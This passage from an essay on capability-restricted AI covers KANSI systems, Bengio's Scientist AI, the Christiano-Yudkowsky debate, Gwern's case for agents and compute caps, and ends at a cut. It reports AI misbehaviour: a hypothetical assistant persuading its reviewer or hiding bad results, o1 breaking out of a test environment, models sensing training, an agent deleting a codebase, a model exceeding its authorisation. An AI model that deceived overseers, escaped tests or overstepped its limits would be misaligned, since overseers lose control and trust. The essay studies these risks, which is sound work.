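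To prevent mindcrime, the makers would also need a "nonperson predicate", a test that approves only computations that definitely aren't people. Rejecting every computation would be safe, but the AI couldn't think. The test must therefore approve enough harmless computations for the AI to be useful, without approving any that are people. If the AI can modify itself, all of these safeguards must still work after it does.

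Aliens would be easier to leave out of an AI's thinking than humans would. Nobody has ever observed aliens, so an AI that never thinks about them should still be able to explain everything it sees. Humans have left traces everywhere, so an AI that ignores them will often get the wrong answer. This suggests that a subject is easier to leave out if the AI's other work rarely depends on it.

Alternatively, the makers could assemble the AI only from parts they understand, none of which models people in depth. They wouldn't need a detector inside the AI, but they would have to make sure it didn't build a model of people somewhere else. Human monitors might approve each new subject before the AI could study it, and never approve the manipulation of programmers. They would have to be very vigilant, because the AI might propose a new human-modelling project every second, or develop a model of people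 as a side effect of studying an approved subject.

### KANSI

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a hypothetical company that runs well-understood algorithms on an enormous cluster of computers. The resulting AI, an example of a "known-algorithm non-self-improving" (KANSI) system, can solve protein folding and build nanotechnology. Its strength comes from computing power, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself, and staff continuously monitor the problems it is working on.

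Several problems would then become much simpler. If an AI can't rewrite itself, its makers don't have to show that each limit will survive every new version, because the program they inspected is still the one they are running. It should also be easier for them to find out how the AI represents something that matters to them, such as a person or a shutdown button. Makers who know what each part does could also limit particular abilities more easily.

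The company would give up whatever it could have gained from self-improvement. Nobody knows how large that gain would be, or whether a KANSI system could therefore reach a given level of ability before its rivals. Arbital gives this as one reason why MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, did not limit its research to such designs.

Current language models fit the description only partly. Their makers know the training algorithm exactly, but nobody fully understands how the billions of parameters it produces work together. One commenter on the article argues that ordinary training isn't self-improvement, as long as the algorithm doesn't change so much that people can no longer tell what is going on. Another reader asks about an agent that gradually replaces the features it uses to interpret data with better ones. It never edits its own code, but after a while its makers might not recognise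 how it thinks.

Even a company that intends to build a KANSI system might fail to do so. Humans can't redesign their brains, but they invented calculators, and an AI might likewise build something outside itself to do the kinds of thinking that its makers left out of its design. Staff would have to watch for this constantly, and they might still miss some cases. Arbital suggests that the risk depends on the gap between how the AI thinks and how it would prefer to think. Researchers may therefore have to study self-modification even if they want an AI that never modifies itself.

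### Missing functions and blocked functions

Two AI systems may have the same limit for very different reasons. In one, the rest of the system has no use for the missing function, while the other would benefit from the function but something blocks it.

Suppose the laboratory assistant scores each plan by how quickly it will lead to a successful drug. The human reviewer can reject experiments, so a plan gets a higher score if it includes a way to persuade the reviewer to approve them. The makers notice and add a filter that removes persuasive language from the assistant's proposals. But approval still raises a plan's score, so the assistant may start leaving out worrying results instead. If the makers block that as well, the assistant will switch to the next best way of getting approval. Arbital's name for this pattern is "nearest unblocked strategy".

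Now suppose the assistant only ranks molecules by how well they should bind to a target and how toxic they are likely to be. It fills in a standard form for the top ten, and the reviewer's decision doesn't affect any score. Persuasion would not help with anything this assistant computes, so there is no persuasion to filter out. It is also less useful than the other version, because it will keep proposing experiments that any sensible reviewer would reject.

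One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the safeguard gone. Arbital advises designers to pretend that their AI will suddenly get internet access on Tuesday. Without its filter, the assistant that plans for approval would go back to persuading the reviewer, while the one that ranks molecules would carry on as before.

The main argument for building limits into the design is that a limit needs much less guarding when the system has no use for the forbidden function. Otherwise, the system's other abilities will tend to supply substitutes, and its makers must find and block each one. However, the argument applies only while the system's job stays the same. If the company later asked the assistant to get more of its experiments approved, persuasion would become useful again.

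### Scientist AI

A recent design, Scientist AI, goes further and leaves out goals altogether. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference procedure, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the design.

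The 2025 proposal also offers a way to build something like Mateusz's laboratory assistant. A general AI without goals could write the training data for a narrow AI, which would become an expert in one field and learn nothing about persuasion or hacking. Bengio and his colleagues thought such an AI could not escape human control by itself. But if several narrow AIs had goals, they might combine their skills against people, or one might create a more capable successor. The team concluded that an AI with no agency would be safest.

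In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness (its capacity to prefer some outcomes to others) and intelligence. They want to increase intelligence as far as possible while limiting the other two. A very intelligent system with no preferences would have no reason to use its abilities for any particular purpose.

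Scientist AI is almost the reverse of a behaviorist AI, which carries out tasks but knows little about minds. Scientist AI should predict human behaviour as well as it predicts the motion of particles, so its design does nothing to prevent mindcrime. It may seem odd to call this design a capability restriction, since Scientist AI lacks something closer to a motive than a skill. But the design follows Yudkowsky's advice, because the predictor should never search for the answer that would change the world in some preferred way.

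The first step in building a restricted AI is to change the training data. Language models learn by imitating what people have written. People usually write to get something they want, so a model that imitates them may pick up some of their motives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so didn't help with any goal their users gave them.

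LawZero therefore wants to label each claim with its source. If the internet filled up with statements that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would learn to repeat them. The labelled data would record only that a particular website made the claim on a particular date, which is true. The model would then have to explain why the website made the claim. One possible explanation is that the Earth really is flat, but the model would give that a very low probability because it conflicts with almost everything else in the data.

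After training, the system answers a question in three steps:

1. An "Explainer" may propose intermediate statements that would help to settle the question, like the steps of a proof.
2. The "Predictor" estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and uses these estimates to give a probability for the answer.
3. Ordinary computer code asks the Predictor how likely the answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

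Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer the generator and the Predictor the estimator. They hold only the Predictor to a strict standard of neutrality. The Explainer can invent freely, and may even produce misleading arguments, because the Predictor evaluates whatever it proposes.

The Predictor's training must also not depend on what happens when people use its answers. LawZero calls this "consequence invariance". Developers train the Predictor only to explain a fixed set of data. This rules out the reinforcement learning that companies use to make chatbots more helpful. Developers couldn't even compare several versions of the Predictor in use and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best.

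That last rule matters because a forecast can make itself come true. If a trusted AI predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Developers who keep the most accurate forecaster might then choose the one that causes the most bank failures. LawZero would instead ask the Predictor hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the published forecast were 80 percent. Separate code, following rules that people can inspect, would use the answers to choose a forecast that should turn out to be accurate. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to make sure the answers to these hypothetical questions are accurate.

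An AI with no stake in the world is also not curious. If two theories explain the data equally well, the Predictor averages their predictions and does not seek an experiment that would decide between them. In drug research, someone else would have to decide what to test next.

### The safety argument

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor with dangerous hidden goals. Training begins with random parameters, and a random network is too incoherent to pursue a goal. The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions, and it has no goals either. The danger is that the Predictor might pick up goals between the random start and this target.

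They call a Predictor dangerous if the risk that it causes some serious harm is above a set threshold, even when the code that withholds risky answers is working. They then sort all possible Predictors into "loss bands" according to how far each one is from the ideal. At any point in training, under the argument's assumptions,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training has favoured some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For example, if at most one in a trillion Predictors in any band were dangerous, and training could make them at most a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

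Bengio and colleagues think R is tiny because they consider only harms that require large errors or many errors that fit together. For example, to help someone build a weapon in secret, the Predictor might have to underestimate the danger of every purchase and every test. If 100 answers each independently had an even chance of containing the error needed, the chance that all of them would is about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. Bengio and colleagues also expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, so dangerous Predictors could become more common only by accident.

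The formula's result depends almost entirely on the sizes of C and R. Unlike the 100 answers in the example, a neural network's errors are not independent. One false belief, such as that a certain family of viruses is harmless, could make all the relevant answers wrong. The formula would still hold, but R could be much larger than the example suggests. Bengio and colleagues support their estimates mainly with informal arguments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them.

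The argument also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a perfect Predictor will miss it. Bengio and colleagues also set aside interacting groups of Predictors and attacks through the data.

The system is also unfinished. The proposal specifies what the relabelling of the data must achieve, but not a complete method for doing it. It also avoids starting from an existing language model, which may already have absorbed human motives, so LawZero would have to train the Predictor from scratch. It does include retraining an existing model by the same method as an early test. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that much remained to be done and that they were testing the components at increasing scales.

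LawZero researchers have published experiments in which they disturbed the internal activity of ordinary language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the models processed a particular sentence. When asked, the models often identified the sentence perfectly. One of the disturbances imitated dropout, a technique sometimes used in training, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to detect from its own internal activity that it is in training. If so, its good behaviour during training would be weaker evidence of how it will behave later, which is a reason to want an AI with no hidden goals in the first place.

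### Objections to Scientist AI

The Predictor might have hidden goals. An AI's answers need not match what it has worked out internally, a problem researchers call "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language, which should make a plan harder to hide, but the network might represent some things that it can't put into words. Bengio and colleagues accept that they haven't fully solved the problem, but they argue that hidden goals could cause serious harm only through a long series of wrong answers, which training penalises as errors.

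*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique, argues that the method will fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that even a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as an agent. It also doubts that an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 version of Scientist AI avoids this last problem because its Predictor is supposed to forecast the effects of its own answers.

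Others ask what Scientist AI would be for. One proposed use is to check the actions of more powerful AI agents, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from its theorems that such a filter cannot reliably block every harmful request. The paper adds that the filter might work if Scientist AI were as capable as the agent, but then it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. It also questions Bengio's suggestion that one Scientist AI could propose experiments while a second checks that they are safe, because the second seems unnecessary if the design is trustworthy.

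Scientist AI only answers questions, whereas agents also take actions. In an interview with Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that people want agents with goals and are building them. In the short term, he wants to use a non-agentic predictor to improve the monitors that companies already place around their agents. The predictor could improve on those monitors without catching everything. *AI Safety* likewise treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent checks and operational controls.

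LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the Predictor useful also makes deception very unlikely. That may be true of the Predictor by itself, but a customer who wants an AI to run a laboratory, rather than answer questions about one, will need to add something to the Predictor.

A short program could turn the Predictor into something like Karnofsky's agent by listing possible actions, using the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, and carrying out the one most likely to succeed. Bengio and colleagues allow people to build agents on top of the Predictor, as long as the goals are in code that people can inspect and the Predictor checks each action for harm, but their safety argument doesn't cover those agents.

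Fornasiere and colleagues would also let the public ask only factual questions, not questions about how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. A second copy of Scientist AI would filter out forbidden questions. This filter could be switched off, much like the restrictions on current products. The Predictor's lack of goals would be built in, but anyone who removed the filter could still use the Predictor's knowledge of chemistry.

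## The case that a permanent restriction costs too much to keep

The behaviorist and KANSI designs both give up useful abilities to make an AI safer. Paul Christiano argued against both in the comments on Arbital, and Yudkowsky answered him there. Neither disputes that such an AI would lose some ability, but they disagree about how much it would lose and how much safer it would be.

### Christiano's objections

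Christiano begins his comment on the behaviorist design, also on Arbital, by saying he would find it "shocking" if people accepted "such a massive efficacy hit for the sake of safety". He thinks that before they did, all reasonable ways of controlling AI would have to fail, and either the world would have to become very well coordinated or a very well-coordinated group would have to take it over.

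Competition makes coordination important. If one company's AI can't interpret a doctor's vague request and a rival's can, the doctor will probably choose the rival's. The first company can keep its restriction only if it can afford to lose customers or if its rivals accept the same restriction.

Christiano also doubts that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He finds it hard to imagine an AI that people could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He would see such a failure as a sign of a deep problem that would probably cause trouble in another way. If the laboratory assistant is honest with its reviewer only because it has no idea how to deceive anyone, its makers have learned very little about what it would do with any other power they give it.

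This objection is strongest for an AI that has bad goals and is harmless only because it is ignorant. It is weaker when the concern is mindcrime, because even a perfectly obedient AI could simulate a suffering person to make a better prediction.

Christiano objects to KANSI because he sees no meaningful difference between an AI that improves itself and AI systems that help design others. Researchers already use powerful software to build AI, and he expects these tools to improve until human involvement no longer helps. A developer who refuses to use them must therefore continue with weaker systems and progress more slowly than everyone else.

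He therefore puts KANSI in a much larger category of plans to build inefficient AI and then coordinate so that nobody uses something more efficient. He thinks such plans are "clearly doomed" unless the world becomes convinced that its situation is extraordinarily dire.

A KANSI developer might reply that the ban on self-improvement also stops the AI from secretly building a successor that nobody controls. Christiano thinks this protection adds little, because an AI that builds things against its makers' wishes is already out of control. The successor would make matters much worse only if it could become powerful, or hide, before anyone could deal with it. He thinks that expecting this requires an extreme view of how fast AI can improve.

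### When giving up self-improvement costs little

Yudkowsky replied that KANSI is meant for a situation where a large organisation has a great deal of computing power and perhaps a modest lead in algorithms. The organisation gives up any AI help that would make important parts of its system very hard to understand. If that help isn't yet worth much, the organisation can still keep up with a medium-sized rival that uses it.

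Suppose, for illustration, that the large organisation has ten times as much computing power as its rival, and the rival's AI rewrites its own algorithms to be three times as efficient. The large organisation still has about three times as much effective computing power. If the rewriting made the rival's algorithms 30 times as efficient, the rival would have about three times as much. A developer can give up self-improvement without falling behind only while the gain from it is smaller than the developer's other advantages.

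Yudkowsky thinks an AI that its makers can still monitor is worth this sacrifice, because he expects AI to help much more with building AI than with controlling it. He compares the two jobs to fuelling a rocket and aiming it, and thinks aiming is harder. His example is Eurisko, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko improved itself to some extent, but Lenat had to handle all the problems of control himself. Yudkowsky expects future AI-designed algorithms to be just as unhelpful with control.

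Christiano was not convinced, though he suggested some reasons why Yudkowsky might be partly right. Researchers can test a new AI design by running it, but they may have no way to check work on control except to ask a human. That would be a serious obstacle if human judgement were slow and expensive compared with AI, or if the AI were too advanced for humans to oversee. Christiano thought this might explain why humans should do more of the work on control, but he didn't think it showed that AI would be no help.

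He also argued that if people can control one year's AI systems, using those systems to design the next year's does not make the next year's much harder to control. He accepted that keeping the same designs for longer can help, because it gives research on control more time to catch up. But he saw this as trading effectiveness for slightly more safety, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to be claiming a difference in kind.

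Another comment on Arbital traces the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano to their views of how AI projects fail. According to the comment, Yudkowsky thinks building a safe superhuman AI is at least as hard as building a space shuttle that will explode if a single seal is at the wrong temperature. Christiano is less inclined to think that a number of small structural problems will add up to disaster. The commenter admits that this may be a caricature, but it would explain why the two value a restriction so differently. If any flaw may be fatal, it is worth giving up a lot to remove a whole class of them, whereas if people can usually find and repair flaws, handicapping the AI seems to give up too much for the safety it adds.

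Yudkowsky's condition has probably become harder to meet since this exchange. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that AI was contributing more and more to its own improvement. As that contribution grows, a developer needs a larger lead to do without it.

### Why agents might outcompete tools

The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a more general case against restriction in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that agents will outcompete tool AIs, which leave every action to humans, because agents are worth more to their users and because acting makes them more intelligent.

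The first argument uses Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the slowest remaining step takes up most of the time. Suppose the laboratory assistant needs four hours to plan an experiment and its reviewer needs one hour to check the plan. If the assistant becomes ten times as fast, the total falls from five hours to 1.4, but no further improvement in the assistant can bring it below one hour.

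The reviewer caused 20 percent of the delay at the start and now causes about 71 percent. Each time the assistant improves, the laboratory therefore has more to gain from removing the reviewer. Gwern thinks users may even accept an AI that is worse than a human in many ways if it is much faster or cheaper.

This argument is weaker when other parts of the work are also slow. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, a human accounts for half the delay, so speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. A trading firm could not survive that limit. But if the laboratory's cells need three weeks to grow, an extra hour of review hardly matters, and it matters even less in a drug project that will end with years of human trials.

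Besides slowing the system down, the human may stop being useful. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, human errors, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. The remaining human contribution is largely preparing openings in advance.

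An organisation may struggle to keep humans involved even when it wants to. Gwern reports that the US Air Force had great difficulty hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that there were signs of operational pressure leading those pilots to approve decisions without properly checking them.

Gwern also argues that an AI learns better if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose the laboratory assistant wants to find the dose at which a drug starts to harm cells, to within a thousandth of the range it is considering. With randomly chosen doses, it will need roughly a thousand results. If it can choose each dose, it can test the middle of the range, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat. Ten tests are enough, because halving the range ten times divides it by 1,024. Real biology is much noisier, but he cites theoretical results with the same pattern,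 in which the number of examples needed falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), where ε is the error allowed.

Some skills are almost impossible to learn without trial and error. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever pick anything up, so a record of random movements contains almost no successes to learn from. An agent can instead try its best guess, see what happens and improve on it. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves, but became superhuman only after it played against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

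Gwern adds a short proof that agents should be at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act. It also compares only performance, which leaves out the difference, for an owner, between an agent that could refrain from a harmful action and a tool that cannot take it.

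A tool can also learn to behave like an agent without taking any actions in training. Gwern thought this worry was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, but much of that text came from people pursuing goals.

He concedes that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and insists only that the pressure to adopt them will always exist.

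### Acting inside a domain

Defenders of restricted AI can accept much of this, because Mateusz lets a bounded AI act on its own inside its domain. The laboratory assistant may choose its next experiment, run it and learn from the result. The check on each experiment need not be slow, since Mateusz allows a non-AI program to do it.

Gwern's own examples support this reply better than they support unlimited agency. AlphaGo acted only on a Go board. Most of the other actions he lists take place inside a computer, such as deciding which data to study or how long to work on a question. An AI can do all of this without being able to persuade anyone or break into a server. His learning argument therefore shows that a system should be able to act on what it is learning about, which is a much weaker claim than that it should be able to act on everything.

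Gwern's economic argument is harder to answer. Customers who like an assistant that runs experiments may soon want it to do jobs outside its original domain, because each extra job would save someone time. Mateusz hopes developers could switch to bounded systems with "a minimal sacrifice of short-term profits", but he presents this as something people might discover if the approach proved viable.

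Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, question whether a restriction is a sacrifice. Human preferences are too complex to write down, so developers always give an AI a somewhat mistaken objective. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an AI that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe if it is capable enough. Simple or even random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

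Restricting an AI's search might make it more useful as well as safer. In drug discovery, for example, a moderately good search finds molecules that score well because they are promising. A much more powerful search may find molecules that score even better, but only because of a mistake in the scoring. The restricted search would then help patients more.

Even so, a company might not restrict its AI. It would have to know how much to restrict it, and so would face Bostrom's dilemma about stunting an AI too much or too little. Each small increase in capability may also bring in more money until one causes a disaster, and most of the victims would be outside the company.

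*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) partly supports both sides. It states that tasks very often don't need state-of-the-art intelligence, which suggests that many customers would lose little by using a limited system. But it also warns that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice, and that unlearning, while making a model safer, also prevents some good uses of the removed knowledge.

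### What companies have done

Developers have mostly gone in the direction Gwern predicted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that the most advanced systems have become more autonomous, general and intelligent, the three properties whose combination Aguirre wanted to prevent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

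It also argues that engineers can't keep an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix faulty tests.

Customers also have reasons to want limits. An AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*. A company that has read about this may pay for an agent that can't delete anything permanently, but it is less likely to pay for one that can't write code. Such demand favours limits on particular actions over the loss of a whole field of knowledge.

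Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), explains why a developer might be unwilling to lose capabilities permanently. It points out that safety would be easy if it were the only goal, because nobody would have to build advanced AI. DeepMind wants to be safe without unduly giving up the benefits. Many dangerous capabilities also have good uses, so the plan is to use switched restrictions, which block misuse and leave the capability available for everything else. Mateusz likewise says that the biggest AI companies, including DeepMind, are not interested in systems whose safety comes from being bounded.

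The companies have a mixed record of keeping burdensome promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The pledge covered when to stop and did not remove any ability from a model. But a permanent restriction would face the same difficulty, since a company would have to keep accepting the disadvantage while rivals did not. The new policy also fits Yudkowsky's condition quite closely. A developer with a large lead has room to give something up, while one without a lead may decide that it doesn't. Christiano would expect most developers to be without a large lead most of the time.

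OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against Gwern's argument. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had abandoned the model's public release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI therefore held back a finished product in a very competitive market, while Gwern's argument might suggest that no company would.

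OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is weaker evidence that a company would keep a permanent restriction. An agent that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason not to release it, and it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The shelved model still has all its abilities, so OpenAI could release it, or something built from it, once the tests go better. Aguirre warns in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay, that once someone has developed a system at great cost, there will be enormous pressure to use it and a temptation to leak or steal it. A company that never trains a capability into a model avoids that pressure, though it can still change its mind about the next model.

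### How long one company's restriction keeps a capability scarce

Even if a company keeps its restriction, other developers may build the missing capability, and some publish their models for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these open models were about four months behind closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers.

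Suppose the leading company could release an extremely persuasive model in January but leaves that ability out. If open developers are four months behind and the company's decision doesn't slow them down, anyone can download an equally persuasive model in May. If the company meant its restriction to last ten years, the capability would be scarce for four of those 120 months, or about 3 percent of the time.

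The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- No other closed company offers the capability sooner. If a rival releases it in February, it is scarce for only a month.
- Persuasion follows the general trend. Four months is an overall estimate, and an ability that depends on private data, such as records of millions of sales calls, might take open developers much longer to match.
- Open developers don't need a closed model to copy. If they learn the skill by training on a closed model's answers, they have to wait until some other company releases one. With a rival three months behind the leader, the total becomes seven months.
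- The open developers don't leave the ability out themselves, and no law makes them do so.

The result depends much more on the assumption about other developers than on the exact lag. Even if open developers took three times as long to match this particular ability, it would be scarce for only a year, a tenth of the intended period. But if every developer capable of building the model kept the same restriction, the ability could stay scarce indefinitely, as Christiano's point about coordination implies.

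A few months can still be valuable. If the missing capability were hacking, software companies could use the time to repair their systems. The restriction also keeps protecting people after strangers can download a model that has the capability. The laboratory's reviewer, for example, still has an assistant that can't manipulate her. This matters most to someone who worries about losing control of their own AI, but it does little to stop criminals, who can use the other model.

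### What lasting enforcement would require

If individual companies can't keep a capability scarce, governments might. Aguirre proposes limiting the computation that AI uses, since the most capable systems need enormous amounts of it. He compares specialised AI chips to enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Software crosses borders easily, but only a handful of companies make the advanced chips, so governments would have few firms to supervise.

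He measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. His plan has these starting limits, which governments could adjust:

| | Total computation behind a model's output | Speed of operation |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers must report above** | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second |
| **Nobody may exceed** | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second |

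The cap on total operations includes training, so it limits how powerful a model can become. The speed cap stops a system from thinking too fast for people to follow or from doing the work of a vast number of people at once. A system running at the maximum speed would take 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, about 116 days, to reach the total cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

Chips could help with enforcement. Many phones already have hardware that runs only approved software and makes the phone useless if stolen. AI chips with similar features could report their location, block connections to chips not on an approved list, or stop working when a licence expires. If the licences were short-term, a regulator could turn off a model by declining to renew them.

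Aguirre accepts that this would take political agreement. The United States and China would each have to decide not to build superintelligence, then reach an agreement with other countries that all could verify. Otherwise, developers could move to a country without the rules. He also proposes that each country require licences and impose strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, which would give them a financial reason to build limited systems.

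The caps would limit how much ability an AI has, but not which abilities. Aguirre himself calls computation a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. A model well below the cap could still be an expert in persuasion, so the caps couldn't enforce a behaviorist restriction. Another feature of his plan, "attested training", might help more with this by providing cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation that went into a model. An inspector could then confirm that a developer had left a subject out of the training data, although this would not prove that the model lacked ability in that subject.

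The main objection to the caps is that better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation. Suppose a dangerous system needs *N* operations today, the cap is *C*, and the computation it needs halves every *h* years. It will fit under the cap after

*h* × log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*C*) years.

If the system now needs 10<sup>28</sup> operations, ten times Aguirre's cap, and the requirement halves every year, the system will fit under the cap in about 3.3 years. The one-year halving time is only an assumption. If it were six months, the system would fit under the cap in less than two years.

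Governments could respond by lowering the cap at the same rate. If it halved every year, the cap would fall from 10<sup>27</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations in under seven years. Any model large enough to require a report under the original plan would then be illegal. Hardware would also be cheaper by then, so smaller groups could afford a forbidden amount of computation. Inspectors would have to watch many more computers, and eventually perhaps individual chips.

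Aguirre recognises both problems. He writes that the caps will become harder to maintain and may need to be tightened, or that the amount of computation may stop mattering, in which case governments will have to regulate risks or capabilities directly. He defends the caps as a way to gain time and control. Governments that wanted more than that would have to keep lowering the caps, and each reduction would ban new models of a size that developers had been building legally the year before.

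## Whether a capability can be left out of a general system

A ban on an ability can work only if engineers know how to build useful systems that lack that ability. AlphaFold's makers didn't have to try to leave out persuasion, because they trained the system only to predict protein structures. Leaving an ability out of a general system is much harder, because the system uses the same core algorithm for many kinds of work. The work its makers want may depend on the forbidden ability, or the system may be able to rebuild that ability from what they leave in.

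### Needing a function and rebuilding it

Suppose a chemist asks an AI laboratory assistant for "something like the last compound, but less nasty". She might mean that the last compound was toxic, or only that it smelled bad. To work out which, the assistant needs a very small model of her as a person, covering what she has seen and what would bother her. Without that model, it wouldn't understand the request.

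Sometimes an unwanted function comes from a part of the system that its makers need. The standard theoretical agent, which picks whichever action it expects to have the best results, has no separate "drive" or "emotion" to remove, though Yudkowsky mentions that many people have suggested limiting an AI's ambitions this way. The agent may still try to get more computers, because it can work out by ordinary planning that they would help. Its makers couldn't remove this ambition without interfering with the planning.

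A system can rebuild a forbidden ability even when its work doesn't require that ability. Drug researchers want to avoid toxic molecules, so their assistant must be able to predict toxicity. Even if its makers deleted everything it had read about chemical weapons, it could still rank a million molecules from safest to most toxic, and that ranking would identify the most toxic ones.

If the system's work requires a capability, its makers can look for a weaker substitute, such as the crude models of people that a behaviorist design allows. If the system can rebuild the capability after it is left out, they also have to remove some of what it would use to do so, which may be useful for other work.

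### An illustration with sets

A small formal model shows how these problems interact. It is only an illustration, with made-up rules.

Let *K* be the set of capabilities a system starts with. A rule such as *a* + *b* → *c* means that any system with *a* and *b* can work out or learn *c*. The closure of *K*, written cl(*K*), contains *K* and every capability the system can gain by applying the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new.

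To restrict a capability *f*, the makers take it out of *K*, which leaves *K*∖{*f*}. The restriction is

- useful if every task the makers want done is in cl(*K*∖{*f*}), and
- stable if *f* itself is not in cl(*K*∖{*f*}).

Suppose the laboratory assistant starts with six capabilities: reading papers, designing molecules, programming, understanding requests, persuading people, and copying itself to other machines. Its only task is to run a drug project, and there are two rules:

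1. Reading + designing molecules + programming + understanding requests → the drug project
2. Reading + programming → self-copying

The makers could then try three restrictions:

| What the makers remove | Can the assistant run the project? | Does anything they removed come back? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes | No |
| Self-copying | Yes | Yes, through reading and programming |
| Self-copying and programming | No | No |

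The restriction on persuasion holds because the project doesn't need persuasion and no rule lets the assistant regain it from its other abilities. The assistant does regain self-copying, because it can read manuals and write code, and so can work out how to move its own files. The makers can prevent this by removing programming too, but then the assistant can't repair the script that drives its pipetting robot, and the project fails.

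Removing a different capability wouldn't help, because the project in this example always needs reading and programming, and those two are enough for self-copying. More generally, let *N* be the set of capabilities that every way of doing the tasks requires. If *f* is in cl(*N*), any system that can do the tasks can also reach *f*, so no restriction on *f* can be stable and still leave the system useful.

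The makers might do better by dividing the capabilities more finely. Mateusz forbids only the computer engineering the assistant would need to copy itself or escape, not all programming. If repairing a robot's script takes much less skill than that, an assistant with weak programming skills could do the project without falling under the second rule. The makers would then have to keep its programming skill between those two levels.

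The results also depend on the right list of rules. The medical literature contains a good deal of psychology, so perhaps a system that can read it and understand requests can also persuade people. If we add that rule, the restriction on persuasion also fails. Nobody has a complete list of rules for a real system, and a single missing rule can make an unstable restriction look stable.

Adding a capability, or a rule for combining capabilities, can enlarge the set of things a system can do but never shrink it. A more general assistant can therefore do more tasks, but it also has more ways to recover whatever its makers removed. A restriction that held for one version might fail for the next even if no one changed it.

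*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses similar rules to model how language models learn. In its theory, a model acquires an advanced skill only after it has learned all the simpler skills the advanced one requires, along with at least one related concept. Two skills can combine only if the training texts connect them through enough different pairs of concepts, and advanced skills need more of these connections. If real models learn this way, developers might be able to keep the simpler skills behind a dangerous one and remove only the texts that connect them. However, the theory describes what a model learns in training, and a model that reasons well might make the connection itself later.

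### Recombining what remains

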